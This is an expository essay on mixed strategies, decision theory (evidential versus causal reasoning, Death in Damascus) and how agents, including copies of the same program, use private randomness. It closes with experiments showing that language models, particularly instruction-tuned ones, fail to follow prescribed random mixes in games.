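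A player with a biased coin can reach the same line without receiving any fair flips. In Valizadeh and Gohari's proof, the player divides the game into long blocks, records its tosses during one block, and uses a fixed rule to turn them into nearly fair flips for part of the next. It may lose the whole first block, but that hardly matters in a long game. With a 20/80 coin, the player can guarantee almost 0.36 this way, compared with 0.20 if it shows each toss as it lands.

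The rule has to be efficient. A common way to get fair flips from a biased coin is to toss it twice, count heads-tails as heads and tails-heads as tails, and ignore the pair if the tosses match. With a 20/80 coin, this produces only 0.16 fair flips per round and so guarantees 0.08, which is worse than using the coin directly.

Matching pennies has no exact equilibrium if both players have too few random bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that a sufficiently powerful player can always win more than half the rounds on average against an opponent who is short of random bits. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win more than half the rounds, which is impossible. As with two deterministic programs, at least one player could always win more by changing strategy.

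Valizadeh and Gohari also allow the random source to leak. The player's guarantee then depends only on the entropy that remains after the opponent sees the leak. If each toss reaches the opponent with probability α, the guarantee falls to (1 − α)h/2, even if the player never learns which tosses leaked. A player whose fair coin leaks 40 percent of its tosses can therefore guarantee 0.3. The same formula applies to copies that draw partly on a shared source. Only the private part of their randomness adds to the guarantee, and it keeps its full value.

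### A reason to randomize

An agent that has a private coin won't necessarily toss it. Whether language models do so has to be tested by experiment, but even an ideally rational player seems to lack a reason to toss. Against a matcher that mixes evenly, always showing tails is as good as tossing a coin. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, says that a player who expects the others to play their part in a mixed equilibrium has "no affirmative reason" to play its own.

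Gibbard calls such a strategy weakly self-ratifying. A player who knows it is mixing evenly, and thinks its rival has foreseen this, has no reason to change its strategy but also no reason to keep it. Other strategies are less stable. For example, a mismatcher who knows it has settled on tails, and thinks the matcher has foreseen this, will wish it had settled on heads.

Zollman argues that players toss coins to make someone else uncertain, and that their own uncertainty is a side effect. He uses the philosophical problem Death in Damascus, in which a traveller must go to Damascus or Aleppo and Death will wait wherever a perfect predictor expects her. If the predictor can foresee that she will toss a coin but not how it will land, tossing raises her chance of survival from zero to 1/2. She doesn't want to be ignorant of her own destination, and would be just as happy to choose Aleppo outright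 if she could hide that choice from the predictor. If the predictor can still read her mind after the toss, the coin doesn't help, and she will want to toss again as soon as she sees the result.

In matching pennies, the risk of being found out is enough to break the tie. Suppose a mismatcher thinks there is a probability f that the matcher has discovered its mix and will play the best reply, and that otherwise the matcher will mix evenly. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, its expected payoff is

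(1 − f)/2 + f × min(q, 1 − q).

For any f above zero, this is highest only at q = 1/2. With f = 0.1, an even mix earns 0.5 and a fixed pick earns 0.45. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* develops this idea for two-player games in general. In the equilibria the paper constructs, almost all players strictly prefer the choice they make.

This makes the indifference puzzle less of a problem for similar agents than for strangers. A player who meets a stranger may think f is practically zero, but one who meets its own copy has good reason to think the copy already knows how it decides, and therefore good reason to toss the coin.

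Poker players reason similarly. Zollman reports that the professional Annie Duke played against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well. Whenever she changed her play, he adapted faster. She then stopped trying to out-think him and chose a strategy that limited her maximum loss, and she beat him.

### Private information in place of a coin

Many game theorists argue instead that players don't need to randomize, because private information can make their actions unpredictable to other players.

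Zollman describes a simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player puts in $1. One player, the responder, has a number between 0 and 1 that both can see. The other, the bettor, has a hidden number drawn evenly from the same range, and can bet $2 or check. If the bettor bets, the responder can match the bet or fold. The higher number wins if nobody folds.

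Suppose the responder's number is 0.5. The bettor should always bet with a higher number, and should bluff with half of its lower ones. It could choose its bluffs by tossing a coin each time it held a lower number, but a fixed rule, such as betting below 0.25 and checking between 0.25 and 0.5, would work just as well. Either way, when the responder sees a bet, the odds are two to one that the bettor has the better number, and at those odds matching the bet and folding are equally good.

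The responder can know this rule perfectly and still not know whether a particular bet is a bluff. A copy of the bettor playing as the responder wouldn't know either, unless it could see the hidden number.

The economist John Harsanyi showed that small differences in taste can serve as the hidden number. Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a tiny bonus for showing heads, whether it wins or loses. Each bonus is equally likely to be anything from −0.01 to 0.01, where a negative bonus is a taste for tails. The two bonuses are independent, and each player knows only its own. If the rival shows heads half the time, both faces win equally often, so the player does best to show heads if its bonus is positive and tails if it is negative. To the rival, who can't see the bonus, this looks exactly like a fair coin flip. Both players follow fixed rules that are best replies to each other, and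 each has a definite reason for its choice.

The bonuses needn't be balanced, and Zollman works with tastes that lean towards heads. If the bonuses for heads range evenly from −0.01 to 0.02, two in three are positive. But if everyone with a positive bonus showed heads, a mismatcher would do better with tails, so in equilibrium players show heads only if their bonus is above roughly 0.005. The matcher then shows heads 50.25 percent of the time and the mismatcher 49.75 percent. Both figures approach 50 percent as the bonuses shrink towards zero. Harsanyi's theorem extends this result to most games and many distributions of tastes.

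The bonuses must stay private, though, and a resemblance between the players makes that less likely. In the balanced case, suppose the two players receive the same bonus with probability 0.02 and independent bonuses otherwise. Their tastes then point the same way 51 percent of the time. If the matcher follows its own taste, a mismatcher with a taste for heads will face heads with probability 0.51. Tails therefore earns the mismatcher 0.51, while heads earns 0.49 plus a bonus of at most 0.01, so the mismatcher should go against its taste however strong it is. A matcher that expects this will go against its own taste too, and the second-guessing starts again. So when private tastes are this weak, even a very slight resemblance prevents them from substituting for a coin.

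If the copies always have the same bonus, each knows the other's, so neither has private information. In the only equilibrium, both toss real coins with a very slight bias, and each is indifferent between heads and tails. This leaves the puzzle that Harsanyi's argument was meant to solve.

Private information must also be new in each round if it is to replace a coin flip in a repeated game. A player whose taste never changes will show the same face every time if it follows Harsanyi's rule, and any opponent who keeps a record will soon notice.

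Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger went further and interpreted a mixed strategy as a description of what the other players believe. On this view, which Zollman regards as close to a consensus among game theorists who study players' beliefs, each player picks a definite action, and the probabilities express the others' uncertainty about it. Gibbard makes a similar suggestion about two players, Dick and Jane. Perhaps the correct theory of rationality permits Jane to do either A or B, in which case Dick can know that she is rational without knowing which she will do.

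That works well enough for Dick, but if Jane plays an exact copy of herself, the copy can find out which kind of Jane it faces by asking what it would do in her place.

Copies with different experiences may still be able to use their memories as a source of private randomness. Two instances of a program that have spent the day on different tasks have different records in memory, and each could base its pick on some detail of its own record, as the poker player does with the hidden number. The rival must be unable to guess that detail, and it must not favour either face. Tossing a fair coin is easier than checking that a memory meets both conditions.

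## The view that a correlated choice is evidence about the rival

Suppose a mismatcher chooses without tossing a private coin, and its picks match its rival's in 80 percent of rounds. When it settles on heads, it has good reason to think its rival has settled on heads too. Some decision theorists hold that it should take this into account before it chooses, even though nothing it does affects the rival's pick.

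### Dependence through a common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, we should look for a common cause, such as the passing cars that led two people to make the same picks. Spohn (2007) applies this principle to games in *Dependency Equilibria*. He calls the cause of each player's action the player's decision situation, meaning its state of mind as it decides, including its beliefs, desires and intentions. If something earlier shaped both players' states of mind, their actions can be correlated even if the players never interact.

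Spohn admits that the idea looks like "causal nonsense" at first, because each player seems to influence the other at the same moment. He first had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense, and later changed his mind. He answers the objection by saying that the players need only believe in a common cause, though he only sketches this defence. For copies of a program, the common cause is easy to identify, since both run code from the same developer.

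He also says that players are free to break the link between them. He wanted to justify cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players gain by keeping the link. In matching pennies, one player gains by breaking it unless the picks match exactly half the time.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

Spohn's definition starts from a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every pair of actions. Take an action a that a player might choose, and work out its expected payoff using the probabilities of the rival's actions given a. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for both players, every action a that has positive probability does at least as well as any alternative a′:

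Σ P(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) u(a′, b),

where u is the player's payoff and each sum runs over the rival's actions b. If an action has probability zero, P(b | a) is undefined, and Spohn fills the gap by taking a limit of distributions in which every action has some probability.

The economist Robert Aumann defined correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution that both players know, and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. A player who considers disobeying assumes that the rival will still obey.

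Suppose the mediator's instructions match 80 percent of the time. A mismatcher told to show heads infers that the matcher has probably received the same instruction, so it shows tails and wins 80 percent of the time. If the instructions matched less than half the time, the matcher would disobey instead. The only correlated equilibrium of matching pennies is therefore the ordinary one, in which both players mix evenly and independently. (Spohn's formula for Aumann's concept is slightly weaker, because it has players decide whether to disobey before they hear their instructions, but it leaves the same single equilibrium here.)

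In a dependency equilibrium, the mismatcher can't escape by switching. It expects that if it shows tails, its rival will probably turn out to have shown tails too. Spohn finds that the following distribution is a dependency equilibrium for every x from 0 to 1/2:

| | Mismatcher picks heads | Mismatcher picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher picks heads** | x | 1/2 − x |
| **Matcher picks tails** | 1/2 − x | x |

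To check this, note that each row and column adds up to 1/2. Given that one player shows heads, the other shows heads with probability x ÷ 1/2 = 2x, and the same goes for tails. The expected payoffs are then:

- matcher: 2x from heads and 2x from tails
- mismatcher: 1 − 2x from heads and 1 − 2x from tails

Each player expects the same payoff from either face, so the condition holds. At x = 1/4, the picks are independent and each player gets 1/2 on average. At x = 1/2, the picks always match, so the mismatcher gets nothing.

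*Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) turns Spohn's condition into equations. If a and d are the probabilities of matching on heads and on tails, and b and c are the probabilities of the two ways to differ, the equations for matching pennies reduce to ac = bd and ab = cd. When all four outcomes are possible, b and c are nonzero, so multiplying the equations and cancelling bc gives a² = d². Every dependency equilibrium of this kind therefore has a = d and b = c.

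The definition allows even more correlations if some outcomes are impossible. Two players who always match and show heads 70 percent of the time also satisfy it, because the mismatcher expects 0 from either face. So the concept doesn't predict how strongly two players' picks will be correlated, which depends on the common cause. It identifies only the correlations that leave neither player wanting to switch faces.

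Spohn's players also can't toss coins. He says the probabilities in a dependency equilibrium can only represent what others believe about a player, not a deliberate mixture. If each player has a free private coin, most of these equilibria disappear. Tossing gives an expected payoff of 1/2, so the mismatcher tosses whenever x is above 1/4, and the matcher tosses whenever x is below it. If tossing lowers a player's payoff by c, the match rate can differ from 1/2 by at most c before one of them prefers to toss.

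A forum post, *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, proposes a related concept in which a player expects the rival's probabilities to shift along with its own. The result in matching pennies is quite different. Suppose a mismatcher that shows heads with probability q expects the matcher to do so with probability 1/2 + r(q − 1/2), where r is between 0 and 1, and the draws themselves are independent. It then expects to win at a rate of

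1/2 − 2r(q − 1/2)²,

which is highest when q = 1/2. An even mix still earns it the value of the game, because only the policies are correlated. It also has a definite reason to mix evenly, since it expects its rival to share any bias.

### What a private coin is worth

At x = 0.4, the picks match in 80 percent of rounds. A mismatcher's expected payoffs then depend on how it reasons:

| | Evidential reasoner | Causal reasoner |
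|---|---|---|
| Show heads | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Show tails | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Toss a private coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most it would pay for the coin | 0.3 | 0 |

The values for heads and tails are the same as in the earlier example with m = 0.8. A private coin would make the mismatcher's pick independent of its rival's, so a mismatcher who reasons evidentially expects the coin to raise its payoff from 0.2 to 0.5. In general, it would give up as much as 2x − 1/2 of its payoff to use the coin when x is above 1/4.

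The causal reasoner already expects 0.5 without a coin, so it would pay nothing for one. This holds even if it thinks the rival favours one face. If it believes the rival will show heads with probability h, it expects h from tails and 1 − h from heads, and the larger of these is at least the 0.5 it would expect from a coin.

Suppose the coin costs 0.1 per toss. Over 1,000 rounds, an evidential reasoner wins about 500 and pays 100, netting about 400. A causal reasoner pays nothing and wins about 200. The causal reasoner can lose this often and still see no reason to use the coin, because the rival has shown each face about half the time and its past picks don't help predict the next one.

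The two reasoners agree if they can buy the coin in advance. On Monday, a causal reasoner treats its own Tuesday pick like any other future event and expects it to match the rival's 80 percent of the time. It would therefore pay up to 0.3 on Monday for a device that will toss a coin for it on Tuesday, but by Tuesday it would pay nothing for the same device.

### Death in Damascus

Philosophers usually discuss this disagreement through Death in Damascus, a problem Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, in which a traveller tries to avoid Death. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their version, in which Death works from an appointment book prepared weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The traveller dies only if the book names the city he is in.

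This is matching pennies with Death as the matcher. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks better. If he then expects to stay in Damascus, the same reasoning favors Aleppo. A causal reasoner who notices which city he is likely to choose will therefore always prefer the other one.

Arif Ahmed added a coin in "Dicing with Death" (2014). For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin for the traveller, and even Death can't foresee how it will land. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation. Life is worth 10 units and the fee is Δ. If a is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, a causal reasoner expects:

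- 10(1 − a) from going to Aleppo
- 10a from staying in Damascus
- 5 − Δ from the coin

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. Under causal decision theory, the coin is therefore never the best option, whatever the traveller believes about Death. Yet the coin would raise the chance of survival from almost nothing to 1/2, so Ahmed concludes that the theory is wrong.

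### Choices that survive being known

Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if it would still have the best expected effects once the agent knew it was going to choose that act. At x = 0.4, neither face is ratifiable, because a mismatcher that knew it would show one face would prefer to show the other.

Tossing a free coin is ratifiable, because a mismatcher that knows it will toss one expects 0.5 from every option. The ratifiability requirement therefore gives a causal reasoner a reason to toss that it otherwise lacks. But if the coin costs 0.1, a mismatcher that knows it will pay for the toss expects 0.4 from tossing and 0.5 from showing heads, so no option is ratifiable. The requirement explains why an agent should use a free coin, but not why it should pay any amount for one.

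### Deliberating to a stable point

Another reply is that the causal reasoner in these examples stops thinking too early. Armendt describes an approach by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent gradually becomes more confident that it will do whatever currently looks better and updates its other beliefs as it goes.

Take a mismatcher whose picks match its rival's 80 percent of the time. If it thinks it will show heads with probability q, it should expect the rival to show heads with probability

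0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

At q = 0.9, this is 0.74, so tails looks better and q should fall. At q = 0.3, it is 0.38, so heads looks better and q should rise. The process settles at q = 1/2, where heads and tails look equally good and something other than deliberation has to break the tie.

Harper thought that such an agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Lu asks why anyone would then pay a merchant for randomness. Nobody should pay if the rival can't predict how the tie will break, but then the picks would match only half the time. The reply removes the correlation that caused the problem and gives no reason to ignore any correlation that remains.

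The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, separates the possibilities. He gives these average payoffs, where survival is worth 10 and d is the merchant's fee:

| What Death can predict | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

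The evidential reasoner does worse in two of the four cases, but only because the table doesn't include staying undecided as an option. If it did, the reasoner would choose that option whenever Death couldn't predict the tie-break, and would also score 5.

Similar agents are most likely to be in the third case, where the rival can predict the tie-break but not the coin flip. If a program breaks ties alphabetically, its copy can predict the result, as it can for any tie-breaking rule that uses no private random draw.

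Schwarz concedes that causal deliberation has no stable point in that case. An undecided traveller can be sure of dying, so any definite choice looks better than staying undecided. But a traveller who is sure he will pay for the coin will think it cheaper to ride straight to Aleppo. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation here, or may need an extra rule. He adds that a decision to toss the coin scores best among the unstable states, which brings him close to Ahmed's advice.

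The philosophers who defend stable points also disagree about what an agent should do on reaching one. Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) argues that a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, often miscalculates expected utility. Plommer tentatively prefers James Joyce's alternative, which, as Lu describes it, allows an agent to break the tie in any arbitrary way. An agent facing its copy could therefore break the tie in a way the copy can predict.

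In a later post, Schwarz gives a case in which deliberating is a mistake. Death correctly predicts which city a person will choose only 60 percent of the time, but his sister instantly kills anyone who ends up unsure where to go. It seems best to pick a city and go, though neither city is ratifiable.

### Is the prediction believable?

Lu doubts that Death could predict the tie-break at all, because past behaviour is a poor guide to a situation the traveller has never faced. Lu argues that even a perfect simulation of the traveller's reasoning would only reach the point of indecision, because what happens next looks random to the traveller too.

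That last step is doubtful, because someone else can know how an agent will break a tie even when the agent doesn't. If the tie-break comes from a pseudorandom generator, a rival with the same seed can run the simulation past the point of indecision and see which option the agent picks.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the shot's direction but leaves a small scar. In one version, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment, and the gadget clearly helps. In the other, the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then leave a scar without helping the kicker, and that Ahmed's coin is no different.

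But if the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time, while those who don't will almost never score. Lu accepts that if Ahmed's case is possible, causal reasoners with no free way to randomize fare badly in it. Lu blames their situation, because a rational agent can only make the best of the options it has.

This defence is more convincing for other puzzles about predictors, in which the agents who do badly would have done even worse by choosing differently. Here, a mismatcher that refuses the coin would have done better by tossing it. In 1,000 rounds at x = 0.4, it loses about 800, but if it had tossed a coin against the same picks by its rival, it would have lost only about 500.

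### Noticing an inclination

The evidential calculation also assumes, questionably, that the match rate will stay at 80 percent whichever face the mismatcher shows. Suppose the common cause works by giving both players an urge towards the same face. If the mismatcher notices an urge towards heads, it can infer before choosing that the rival probably feels the same urge. If the rival acts on that urge, the mismatcher can show tails and win 80 percent of the time. Its final pick gives it no further evidence about the rival, so evidential and causal reasoning lead to the same choice, and buying a coin would waste money.

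Philosophers call this the tickle defence of evidential decision theory, after the sensation that reveals the common cause. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that an adequate model of deliberation lets an agent break such correlations by examining its own beliefs and desires. But in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) extends Huttegger's approach to unstable problems and finds that it doesn't give a definite answer to them.

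Whether the coin is worth buying therefore depends on how much of each player's choice the common cause determines. If it produces only a first inclination, as a shared habit is likely to, an agent may do better by noticing the inclination and going against it, though its rival may anticipate this. If it also determines how many times each player second-guesses itself and how each breaks ties, as with a shared seed that determines the final pick, noticing the inclination doesn't help, and only something outside the common cause can make the picks independent.

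### Extracting money

A causal reasoner has to pick something in matching pennies, but it could decline to play the game described in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer has no way to randomize that she can't predict.

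Whichever box the buyer takes has a 0.25 probability of containing money. The expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents, so an evidential reasoner declines to buy.

A causal reasoner buys a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. To the reasoner, that box seems worth at least $1.50, for a profit of at least 50 cents.

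The seller only needs to be right more than half the time about which box the buyer will take, provided she adjusts the prize. If she is right 60 percent of the time, she can put $2.25 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The causal reasoner values one of the boxes at $1.125 or more, but the box it buys contains 90 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a causal reasoner must be completely unpredictable to be safe, and people generally aren't. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

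They then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causal reasoner knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers, but on Monday it can't bind itself to refuse on Tuesday.

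### Doubts about the bets

A buyer that deliberates to a stable point ends up undecided between the two boxes. Both still look profitable, so it never becomes inclined to buy neither. If the seller can predict how the buyer will break the tie, the buyer still loses.

A buyer that picks a box by tossing a private coin wins $3 half the time and makes an average profit of 50 cents. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an ordinary causal reasoner never strictly prefers to toss, and that an extra cent in one box may be enough to stop it tossing. The seller can also watch for a toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing would then lose the buyer money, so it picks a box without tossing, and the seller profits as before.

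Armendt regards penalties for randomizing as artificial restrictions on the agent's options. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that detecting a toss is no less realistic than predicting a choice. With copies, detecting a toss may be easier than predicting a choice, since the code shows whether a program tosses a coin even if it doesn't show how the coin will land. But the seller can't just leave both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, because a buyer who thinks she has predicted one will expect empty boxes and won't buy either.

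A causal theorist might also say that the Monday payment shows only that people see things differently at different times. That is a good answer when something important, such as the prediction, happens between Monday and Tuesday. Here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more control over the boxes on Monday than on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of causal decision theory in which the buyer follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This buyer refuses to pay the 20 cents, but still loses money on average if the seller offers the boxes without warning.

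A more promising change lets the buyer hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case in that range. Box 1 is probably empty under one probability in the range and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the buyer declines both. The same rule gives a coin its full value in matching pennies. If a mismatcher thinks the chance that its rival will show heads could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, choosing either face has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.2, while flipping a coin guarantees a chance of 0.5. The mismatcher would therefore pay up to 0.3 for the coin, the same amount as an evidential reasoner at x = 0.4.

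Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* appeals to risk aversion instead, but calls the right causal response to pure instability an open problem. A sufficiently cautious buyer would decline a box that seemed equally likely to gain it $2 or lose it $1. But this caution wouldn't make a mismatcher pay for a coin. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to show either face, it would see an even chance of winning whether it showed heads or tossed a coin, so the two options would seem equally risky.

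## Whether language models act unpredictably

The case for private randomness assumes that an agent chooses the right mix and then carries it out. A language model might fail at either step. It might settle on heads when it should toss a coin, or it might decide to toss a coin and then answer "heads" every time.

### How a language model makes a choice

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step its neural network gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software then draws one token at random with those probabilities. If the model has to answer in one word, and "heads" scores g points more than "tails", the odds in favour of heads are

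e^(g/T) to 1,

where T is the temperature, a setting that users can often change. With g = 2, the probability of heads is 88 percent at T = 1 and 73 percent at T = 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

A language model run at any temperature above zero already has a source of randomness in the software that draws its tokens. A copy given the same prompt could do mixed-strategy simulation, meaning it could work out the probabilities but not which tokens will be drawn. How unpredictably the model acts therefore depends mainly on the probabilities the network produces.

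Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The software draws the reasoning tokens at random too, so two runs can produce different reasoning and end in different picks. The probability of heads is then the proportion of runs that end in heads, and an opponent has to run the model many times to estimate it.

### Following a prescribed mix

The simplest test of whether a model can act unpredictably involves no opponent. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 times. As the stated probability passed one half, the answers jumped from nearly all 0s to nearly all 1s. At 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" twice in 100 tries, and raising its temperature to the maximum made practically no difference. It also strongly preferred some words. At even odds, it chose "sun"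 over "moon" 98 percent of the time, but when the prompt lowered the probability of "sun" to 49 percent, it never chose "sun".

Foster (2026), a different Foster from the one of the impossibility theorem, ran a similar test in *Do Language Models Mix?* on six newer models. Three have public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster started a new conversation for each prompt and asked the model to choose one of two letters, with a stated probability for each letter. The test used nine probabilities between 1 and 99 percent.

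With reasoning turned on, four of the six models chose the likelier letter every time the odds were uneven. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, but would have chosen it in about 166 if it had followed the instructions. Nemotron chose it in 46 of 3,840 replies instead of about 666. The average gap between the stated and observed probabilities ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points across the six models. A player who took the likelier letter whenever the odds were uneven, and tossed a fair coin when they were even, would have had an average gap of 15.4 points.

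Qwen did worse when it reasoned first, with an average gap of 18.4 points, compared with 9.1 when it answered immediately. A model that reasons can describe a procedure such as "draw a number from 1 to 100 and pick A if it is 30 or less", but it then has to make up the number. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of cases when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. A model that makes up 42 every time will always pick B under this procedure.

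Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one draw at a time. On average, 43 to 52 percent of the answers would have had to change to match the target probabilities. When they asked the same model to write down the probabilities instead, the error was 3 percent. The model can repeat the probabilities it is given, but its individual answers don't follow them.

Even at the highest available temperature, a language model's choices can remain predictable. On some of the tasks tested, the top answer's logit was more than 14 points above the next, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1. At 2, the highest setting available, a 14-point lead would still give odds of about 1,100 to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

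When the lead is smaller, a higher temperature adds variety, but it pushes two options towards 50/50 even if the player needs a different mix. The higher temperature also affects every other token. At T = 2, 13 percent of Gemma's immediate answers in one of Foster's tests were unusable.

### Seeing past choices

A model that keeps picking the same letter might vary its choices if it could see its earlier ones. Foster tested this by having each model make ten decisions in a row, with its earlier choices listed in the prompt.

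At even odds, the record brought five of the six models to within 5 percentage points of an even split. They did this by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. An opponent who always bet on a switch would therefore win at least 80 percent of rounds after the first, despite the nearly even split. Nemotron, the sixth model, tended to repeat its previous letter.

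The totals were also too regular. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads about a quarter of the time, but all 48 of Gemma's sequences had exactly five of each letter. When the prompt asked for one letter with probability 1/3, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while chance would produce about 12 such sequences. An opponent who knows a player fills quotas like this can count the picks so far and predict the last ones. The three commercial models and Nemotron kept choosing the likelier letter almost every time when the odds were uneven.

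Yang and Zhang found the same compensation within single replies. When they asked for two answers at once, the first followed the earlier pattern and the second tended to offset it. When the target for "1" was 49 percent, models nearly always wrote "0" and then "1".

### What training does to the odds

Developers build most language models by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Several experiments indicate that the second stage causes much of the models' difficulty in acting unpredictably.

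Jang and colleagues measured sampling errors at each stage of OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every intermediate version. The error was 24 percent for the base model, 32 percent after training on example answers, 41 percent after training on people's preferences and 44 percent after reinforcement learning. To check whether more training of any kind would have this effect, they also tested a version of Qwen2.5 whose developers had continued training it on a huge amount of text, mostly code. Its error was 17 percent, compared with 20 percent for the base model and 54 percent for the instruction-following version.

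A likely reason is that this training usually scores each answer separately. A model then gets the highest average score by giving the best answer every time, and it earns nothing extra for splitting evenly between two answers. Jang and colleagues propose scoring groups of answers instead, so that a model could earn credit for variety, but they have not tried it.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested how much this hurts models in games. It compared the base model of Llama 3.1, at two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), with four "aligned" versions, which had received further training. Each version played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that read the model's probabilities before every move and played whatever beat the most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the adversary searched the place where the model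 was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect randomizer | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, example answers | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, preferences | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
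| Tulu, full training | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The adversary was given the probability of each move but not the move the model drew, so all its gains came from bias in those probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, its winning rate is the average probability of the model's most likely move, which would be 33 percent if the model gave all three moves equal probability. The rate was 48 to 49 percent against the base models and 67 percent against Meta's larger aligned model.

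The aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no such consistent pattern, but they still lost far more often than they won. Further training seems to strengthen a bias that the base models already have.

Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities directly, but an opponent who can run the same model could estimate them, and could read them exactly if the model's weights are public.

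### Choosing a mix

In ordinary matching pennies, the right mix is obvious. Foster used a version in which it isn't, taken from a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. The payoffs below are multiples of a base prize, with the matcher's first:

| | Mismatcher picks heads | Mismatcher picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher picks heads** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Matcher picks tails** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

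At k = 2, this is the usual game with 1 added to every payoff. Foster also set k to 4 and 8, which makes a match on heads much more valuable to the matcher.

Suppose the matcher picks heads with probability p. The mismatcher then expects 2 − p from heads and 1 + p from tails, which are equal at p = 1/2. If the mismatcher picks heads with probability q, the matcher expects kq + (1 − q) from heads and q + 2(1 − q) from tails, which are equal at q = 1/k. So in equilibrium, a bigger prize for matching on heads doesn't change how often the matcher picks heads, but it makes the mismatcher pick heads less often.

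With reasoning turned on and k = 8, each of the six models playing as matcher picked heads, the option with the prize, in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. Goeree and Holt's human players did so 96 percent of the time.

At k = 2, each model's picks as matcher divided almost evenly because the models nearly always picked whichever option came first, and Foster had put each option first equally often. The prompts used neutral letters in place of heads and tails, and Gemma picked the first letter in all 1,440 of its replies. The even split was therefore not a result of mixing. An opponent who didn't know the order would have faced something like Osborne's crowd of people who each always show the same face, but one who knew it would have won nearly every round.

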